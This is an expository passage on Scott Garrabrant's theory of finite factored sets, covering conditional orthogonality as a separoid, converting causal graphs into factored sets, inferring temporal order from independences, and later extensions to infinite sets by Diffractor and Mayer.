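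For partitions, the first four separoid axioms are equivalent to Garrabrant's. The last also holds for conditional orthogonality, because a known variable has an empty history. Conditional orthogonality is therefore a separoid. Theorem 2 goes beyond the separoid axioms because it also proves composition, which is not one of them.

Constantinou and Dawid also define a strong separoid, which satisfies an additional axiom related to intersection. Suppose that Z and W are both functions of Y. If X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ Y | W, then X ⊥ Y | (Z ∧ W), where Z ∧ W is the most informative variable that is a function of Z and also a function of W.

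Conditional orthogonality also obeys this axiom, which we can prove with the fundamental theorem. Take a product distribution that gives every world positive probability. The first premise implies that the probability of X = x given Y depends only on the value of Z, and the second implies that it depends only on the value of W. It therefore depends only on Z ∧ W, so X is independent of Y given Z ∧ W. The third step of the theorem's proof needs only distributions of this kind, so the orthogonality follows.

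Intersection fails in the example because it drops the condition on V. The information common to V and A ∨ B is V itself, so the premises imply only that Q is orthogonal to A ∨ B given V, which is true. Dropping the condition is valid when two variables have no information in common, but not when one is a function of the other.

### Turning a graph into a factored set

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to convert any directed acyclic graph into a factored set with one factor for each combination of a node and a setting of its parents. Each factor gives the value its node takes when the parents have that setting. To find a node's value in a given world, we first find its parents' values and then read off the matching factor. A node without parents has a single factor.

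Consider the chain X → Z → Y, with two values for each node. It has five factors: X, Z₀, Z₁, Y₀ and Y₁. Here Z₀ is the value of Z if X = 0, and the others are defined similarly, so there are 32 worlds. The histories are

- h(X) = {X};
- h(Z) = {X, Z₀, Z₁};
- h(Y) = {X, Z₀, Z₁, Y₀, Y₁}.

A node's history consists of its own factors and those of its ancestors, so one node is an ancestor of another exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the factored set.

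Given Z = 0, Y equals Y₀, so the history of Y shrinks to {Y₀}. The history of X grows to {X, Z₀, Z₁}, because whether Z = 0 depends on these three factors together. These histories are disjoint, as they are given Z = 1, with Y₁ in place of Y₀. So X ⊥ Y | Z, which agrees with d-separation.

D-separation and conditional orthogonality agree on the nodes of every graph. A distribution fits a graph if it is the product of the probabilities of each node given its parents. Using these conditional probabilities as the distributions of the factors gives a product distribution under which the nodes have the same joint distribution. Conversely, every product distribution on the factored set gives the nodes a distribution that fits the graph. Sets of nodes are therefore conditionally independent in every distribution that fits the graph exactly when they are conditionally independent in every product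 distribution. The first condition is equivalent to d-separation by a classical theorem, and the second is equivalent to conditional orthogonality by the fundamental theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the classical theorem as a special case of their own, but this proof of the agreement relies on the classical theorem and so cannot be used to derive it. They say that a direct proof is also possible.

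The converted factored set can be large, since a node with k two-valued parents contributes 2ᵏ factors. The natural graph for the running example yields eleven factors and 2,048 worlds, compared with three factors and eight worlds in the original. The converted set is larger because the graph does not specify how V depends on A and B, while the original factored set specifies that V is their xor.

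A factored set cannot always be converted into a causal graph. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a three-valued variable and a second variable that records whether the first is greater than zero. Their proof applies d-separation to a node and itself, which the usual definition for disjoint sets does not allow. The running example avoids this problem. For almost every choice of probabilities for A, B and C, the independences among the five variables are exactly the orthogonalities of the three-bit factored set, and no graph on those variables is a perfect map of them.

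## What the theorem contributes to inferring temporal order

Garrabrant infers temporal order from the probabilities of observable outcomes. An observer reads each independence as an orthogonality and each dependence as a failure of orthogonality. If one variable comes before another in every factored set that fits these readings, the observer infers that order.

### Factored set models

Let Ω be the set of outcomes that the observer can tell apart. A model of Ω consists of a factored set and a function that maps each of its worlds to the outcome seen there. Different worlds may give the same outcome, so a model can contain unobserved structure. In the comments on MIRI's transcript, Garrabrant describes flipping a biased coin, then rolling a six-sided die after heads or a ten-sided die after tails. There are 16 outcomes, but the model has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 worlds, because each world also specifies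 what the unrolled die would have shown.

Every variable on Ω is also a variable on the worlds of the model, so it has a history there. The observer's evidence is an orthogonality database, which lists statements X ⊥ Y | Z that must hold and others that must fail. A database is consistent if at least one model fits it. The observer infers that X is before Y if h(X) is strictly contained in h(Y) in every model that fits the database.

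### Two observed bits

Suppose an observer sees only A and V, with these probabilities:

| | V = 0 | V = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| A = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

A and V are dependent, since P(A=0, V=0) = 0.63 but P(A=0) · P(V=0) = 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.462. The graphs A → V and V → A can each produce any joint distribution of two bits, so the distribution doesn't determine the direction of the arrow in a graph on these two nodes.

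Let B = A xor V. The probability that B = 1 is 0.1 both when A = 0 (0.07/0.70) and when A = 1 (0.03/0.30). So the observer records that B is independent of A (A ⊥ B) and that B is not constant. Garrabrant's argument uses these two facts.

1. V and B together determine A, so h(A) ⊆ h(V ∨ B). By the union rule, h(V ∨ B) = h(V) ∪ h(B).
2. Since h(A) and h(B) share no factor, h(A) ⊆ h(V).
3. The same reasoning with A and B exchanged gives h(B) ⊆ h(V).
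4. B is not constant, so h(B) contains some factor. That factor is in h(V) but not in h(A), so A is strictly before V.

Step 1 uses the half of the union rule that proves composition, but we can also use the axioms directly. Suppose some factor U in h(A) were missing from h(V). It is also missing from h(B), so U ⊥ V and U ⊥ B. Composition gives U ⊥ (V ∨ B), and decomposition then gives U ⊥ A, which is false. This argument would not work for independence in a single distribution, which can violate composition.

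Pearl's method would also put A before V in this example if someone added B as a third node. A ⊥ B is the only independence among the three variables, and the collider A → V ← B is the only graph with exactly that d-separation. Factored sets add a systematic reason to look at B and a theory that can handle all 15 partitions of the four outcomes together. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already used independences between functions of variables for causal discovery, in the special case of two binary variables.

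Garrabrant's three-bit example extends the order by one step. In the notation of the running example, the observer sees A, V and Q and records that A ⊥ B, A ⊥ Q | V and B ⊥ Q | V. The observer also records that Q is orthogonal to neither A nor B, and that V does not determine Q. In every model that fits these observations, A is strictly before V and V is strictly before Q. With only the three observed nodes, A ⊥ Q | V would fit a chain in either direction, or V as a common cause.

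### Reading independence as structure

All of this assumes that A and B are independent because of structure and not by coincidence, which the table cannot establish. Garrabrant and colleagues call a factored set a model of a distribution if some product distribution on its worlds gives the observed probabilities. By this definition, every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor whose values are the outcomes. In that model, A, V and B all have the same history, and the independence of A and B is a coincidence.

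Such accidental independences never hold throughout a region of the space of product distributions, so Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that an independence that does is structural. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) proves a similar result for infinite sets. But an observer usually has only one distribution. The evidence would be stronger if A and B stayed independent while the biases of the same system's parts varied.

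A finite sample gives only an estimate of one distribution. Suppose the true probabilities in the table were 0.62, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.27. Then B = 1 would have probability 0.114 when A = 0 and 0.100 when A = 1, so A and B would be dependent and the argument would not apply. The difference is only 0.014, and its standard error in a sample of 1,000 is about 0.021, so the observer would usually miss the dependence and infer an order anyway. The risk of this error grows with the number of variables. The 4,140 partitions of eight outcomes form about 8.6 million pairs, some of which will look independent by chance.

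A commenter on MIRI's transcript, cousin_it, raised a different difficulty. Let X be whether a person has a car on Monday and Y whether they have one on Tuesday. If people without cars get them more often than owners lose them, X is not independent of X xor Y, even though Monday comes before Tuesday. Garrabrant replied that the independence implies the order, but not the converse.

That is correct, but the two-bit example is a special case. V differs from A with probability 0.1 whether A is 0 or 1. If we convert the graph A → V into a factored set, V has separate factors for A = 0 and A = 1, and nothing in the structure makes the two error rates equal. Their equality would then be a coincidence, as would the independence of A and B. When cousin_it asked which coincidences the method accepts, Garrabrant answered that what counts as a coincidence depends on the class of structures considered.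 The inferred order therefore depends on a prior preference for models in which the same source of noise acts whether A is 0 or 1.

### Checking a database with the axioms

Theorem 2 gives the observer a quick check. Orthogonality obeys the five axioms in every model, so the observer can add to the database any statements that follow from it by the axioms. If this leads to a contradiction, no model fits the database.

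Another of cousin_it's examples illustrates the check. Let X be whether a person is above the median height and Y whether they are above the median age. Suppose both are true of 35% of people, neither is true of 35%, only X is true of 15%, and only Y is true of 15%. Then W = X xor Y is 1 with probability 0.3 given either value of X, and also given either value of Y. An observer who noticed only W ⊥ X would infer that height comes before age, and one who noticed only W ⊥ Y would infer the opposite. If the database contains both, composition gives W ⊥ (X ∨ Y). Since X and Y determine W, decomposition then gives W ⊥ W, which means that W is constant. But W is not constant, so the database has no model.

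Two fair, independent bits and their xor fail in the same way. Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle to one hoped-for application, inferring causality among logical sentences. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others developed earlier, assigns probabilities to such sentences. Garrabrant expects four equally likely combinations to occur often in these probabilities, at least approximately, and the method for inferring temporal order has no reasonable way to handle them.

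In the comments on the talk, Garrabrant advised avoiding probabilities of exactly 1/2 unless there is a specific reason to use them. Garrabrant also proposed a repair that would add symmetries to a factored set, swapping factors or the values of a factor. Some independences would then come from symmetry and others from orthogonality, which would make it harder to infer orthogonality from an observed independence. The change would also require a new version of the fundamental theorem.

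Garrabrant also asked whether the axioms characterize the consistent databases among those that settle every triple, and they do not. One counterexample is the database on the four outcomes of two bits A and B in which X ⊥ Y | Z holds exactly when Z determines X or Z determines Y. This relation obeys all five axioms. Now let X be "A = 0 and B = 1" and let Y be "A = 1 and B = 1". When A = 0, Y is constant, and when A = 1, X is constant, so X ⊥ Y | A holds in every model. But A determines neither X nor Y, so X ⊥ Y | A fails in the database. The database therefore has no model even though it satisfies the axioms, which are necessary but not sufficient for consistency.

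### Searching for an order

In 2021, Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm can always decide if a temporal relation follows from a database. Searching through models can refute a relation by finding a model in which it fails, but without a limit on the size of the models, the search can never confirm one. Searching through proofs like the one for two bits can confirm a relation, but may never end if the relation does not follow.

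For a given Ω, the histories and conditional histories of its variables can overlap in only finitely many patterns, so beyond some size, no new patterns appear in larger models. If we could compute that size, we could settle every question by searching all models up to it. Garrabrant listed finding such a bound as an open problem, along with writing a program that could handle even small examples efficiently. The 2024 and 2025 papers develop the theory of the relation but do not supply such an algorithm, and Mayer still lists causal discovery as future work.

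A distribution may also carry evidence about its factors even when it has no interesting independences. A product distribution on n two-valued factors has n free parameters, while an arbitrary distribution on Ω has |Ω| − 1. If Ω has more than n + 1 outcomes, the distributions that the factors can produce form a surface of lower dimension than the space of all distributions. Garrabrant suggests that the shape of this surface could be used to infer something about the factors without first building an orthogonality database.

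### What "before" means

Even if the inference succeeds, what the observer has learned is debatable. In another of cousin_it's examples, Alice looks into three envelopes and Bob looks into ten, including Alice's three. Alice's knowledge has the smaller history, so it is strictly before Bob's. This is true whether Alice looks first and tells Bob what she saw, or Bob looks first and tells Alice what is in her three envelopes. For cousin_it, the relation is less about causes than about which variable "depends on fewer basic facts".

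Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that "causal" is not quite the right word, but argued that the contents of three envelopes do seem to be upstream of the contents of all ten. If Alice could misread an envelope, what she perceived would be a different variable from the contents, and would no longer be strictly before what Bob perceived. Garrabrant largely accepted this account. In Garrabrant's view, a variable is just the information it carries, so two variables with the same information cannot be at different points in time. Pearl's graphs allow them to be, and Garrabrant considers this the largest disagreement between the two theories.

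When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from an inferred order, Garrabrant admitted to not having a great answer but offered several partial ones. One is that if X is before Y, anything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved the converse, so orthogonality alone determines the order. Composition makes this more useful, because facts that are each orthogonal to Y are also orthogonal to Y when combined, and the combination is therefore orthogonal to X.

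The order in a factored set need not match clock time. Garrabrant describes a machine with two cells that, at each step, keeps the first cell fixed and replaces the second with the xor of the two. Starting from A and B, it holds A and V = A xor B after one step, and A and B again after two. B is before V in the factored set, even though B reappears after V in clock time. Garrabrant explains that the independent variables at later times restate the initial state.

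The order can also rank concepts. In a variation on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is blue and 0, or green and 1. Number, colour and bleenness are related as A, B and V are, so when the probabilities are biased, the method puts number and colour before bleenness. Garrabrant takes this as a formal sense in which number and colour are more basic concepts than bleenness.

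### Interventions

In the graph A → V ← B, Pearl's intervention do(V=1) cuts V off from its usual causes and sets it to 1, leaving A and B unchanged. The three-bit factored set has no direct counterpart to this operation. If A and B are both 0, the intervention would require a world where they stay 0 and V is 1, but none of the eight worlds is like this.

Garrabrant changes a world by using the chimera function to make a hybrid. This gives a definite result when the variable being changed carries all the information in its history, and Garrabrant calls such a variable counterfactable. A is counterfactable but V is not, because flipping either A or B in the world 000 would change V from 0 to 1.

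Sometimes the choice of bit makes no difference. Flipping either bit also changes Q from 0 to 1, so the change to V has a definite effect on Q. Garrabrant calls V counterfactable relative to W if (A ∨ B) ⊥ W | V, or in general if V makes the factors in its history irrelevant to W. This holds for W = Q and fails for W = A. The condition is a conditional orthogonality, so Theorem 2 applies. If V is counterfactable relative to Q and relative to C, then by composition it is also counterfactable relative to the pair.

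We can recover Pearl's operation by first converting the graph into a factored set. The converted set has four factors for V, one for each setting of A and B. Setting all four to 1 makes V = 1 without changing A or B. But this works only because the larger set no longer requires V to be the xor of A and B. The conversion also requires the graph, which the method was supposed to do without.

### Infinite sets

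Garrabrant's proofs assume finitely many worlds. Infinitely many factors would allow a theory of continuous time, but they cause a problem for the definition of history. For example, we can tell whether an infinite sequence of bits has only finitely many 1s even if we ignore any one bit, so no bit belongs to every set of factors that determines the answer. If we define the history as the intersection of all these sets, it is empty, and the variable is orthogonal to itself even though it can take two values.

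Garrabrant considered three definitions for the infinite case:

- X and Y are orthogonal if disjoint sets of factors generate them.
- The history of X is the intersection of all the sets that generate it, as above.
- X and Y are orthogonal given Z if they are so after the factors have been merged into finitely many groups, with the same grouping for every value of Z.

Garrabrant conjectured that the definition by merging can satisfy the compositional semigraphoid axioms and that the other two cannot.

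Diffractor (2021), in *Countably Factored Spaces*, kept something close to the intersection definition but restricted the variables. The worlds form a compact metric space, and the parts of each partition must be separable in a topological sense. A yes-or-no question about an infinite sequence of bits, for example, is allowed only if finitely many bits always settle the answer, which excludes the question of whether only finitely many bits are 1. All five axioms hold under this restriction, but Lemma 2 needed a new proof because Garrabrant's uses partitions that the restriction forbids.

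Diffractor could prove only one direction of the fundamental theorem, that orthogonality implies independence. According to Diffractor, Daniel Filan had independently extended all the results, including both directions of that theorem, to countable sets of worlds, which can have only finitely many factors.

Mayer proves both the five axioms and the fundamental theorem for any family of independent random variables, finite or infinite. The theory ignores differences that have probability zero, which removes the puzzle about the infinite sequence. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, the probability that only finitely many independent bits are 1 is always 0 or 1. Mayer's theory therefore treats whether only finitely many of the bits are 1 as a constant, which should be orthogonal to itself. Neither Diffractor nor Mayer uses the merging definition, so their results do not settle Garrabrant's conjecture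 about it.

In the finite theory, whether a set of factors disintegrates an event depends only on which worlds the event contains. Mayer shows that this test fails for continuous variables. In the counterexample, there are two independent coordinates, each of which falls in one of two intervals. Given Z, only four points are possible, and they form a rectangle, so the finite test would treat the coordinates as free to vary separately. But for one choice of the constants, the conditional probabilities of the four points are in the proportions 1 : 1 : 1 : 15/16. Each coordinate is then in its first interval with probability 32/63, and both are with probability 16/63 ≈ 0.254, whereas independence would require (32/63)² ≈ 0.258. Mayer therefore defines disintegration by conditional independence. The history then depends on which events have probability zero, so conditional orthogonality is no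 longer a purely combinatorial relation.

Mayer also extends the two-bit argument to real numbers. Suppose X and Y are not constant and X is independent of X + Y, as when Y is independent noise minus X. If the independence is structural, then h(X) ⊆ h(Y), because subtracting Y from X + Y gives X. Mayer applies this to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents in a graph and its own noise term. If no variable is determined by its parents alone, X must be an ancestor of Y in the graph. This gives the inferred order a causal meaning that cousin_it's envelopes lacked, but the assumption about noise rules out the deterministic relationships that factored sets were designed to handle.
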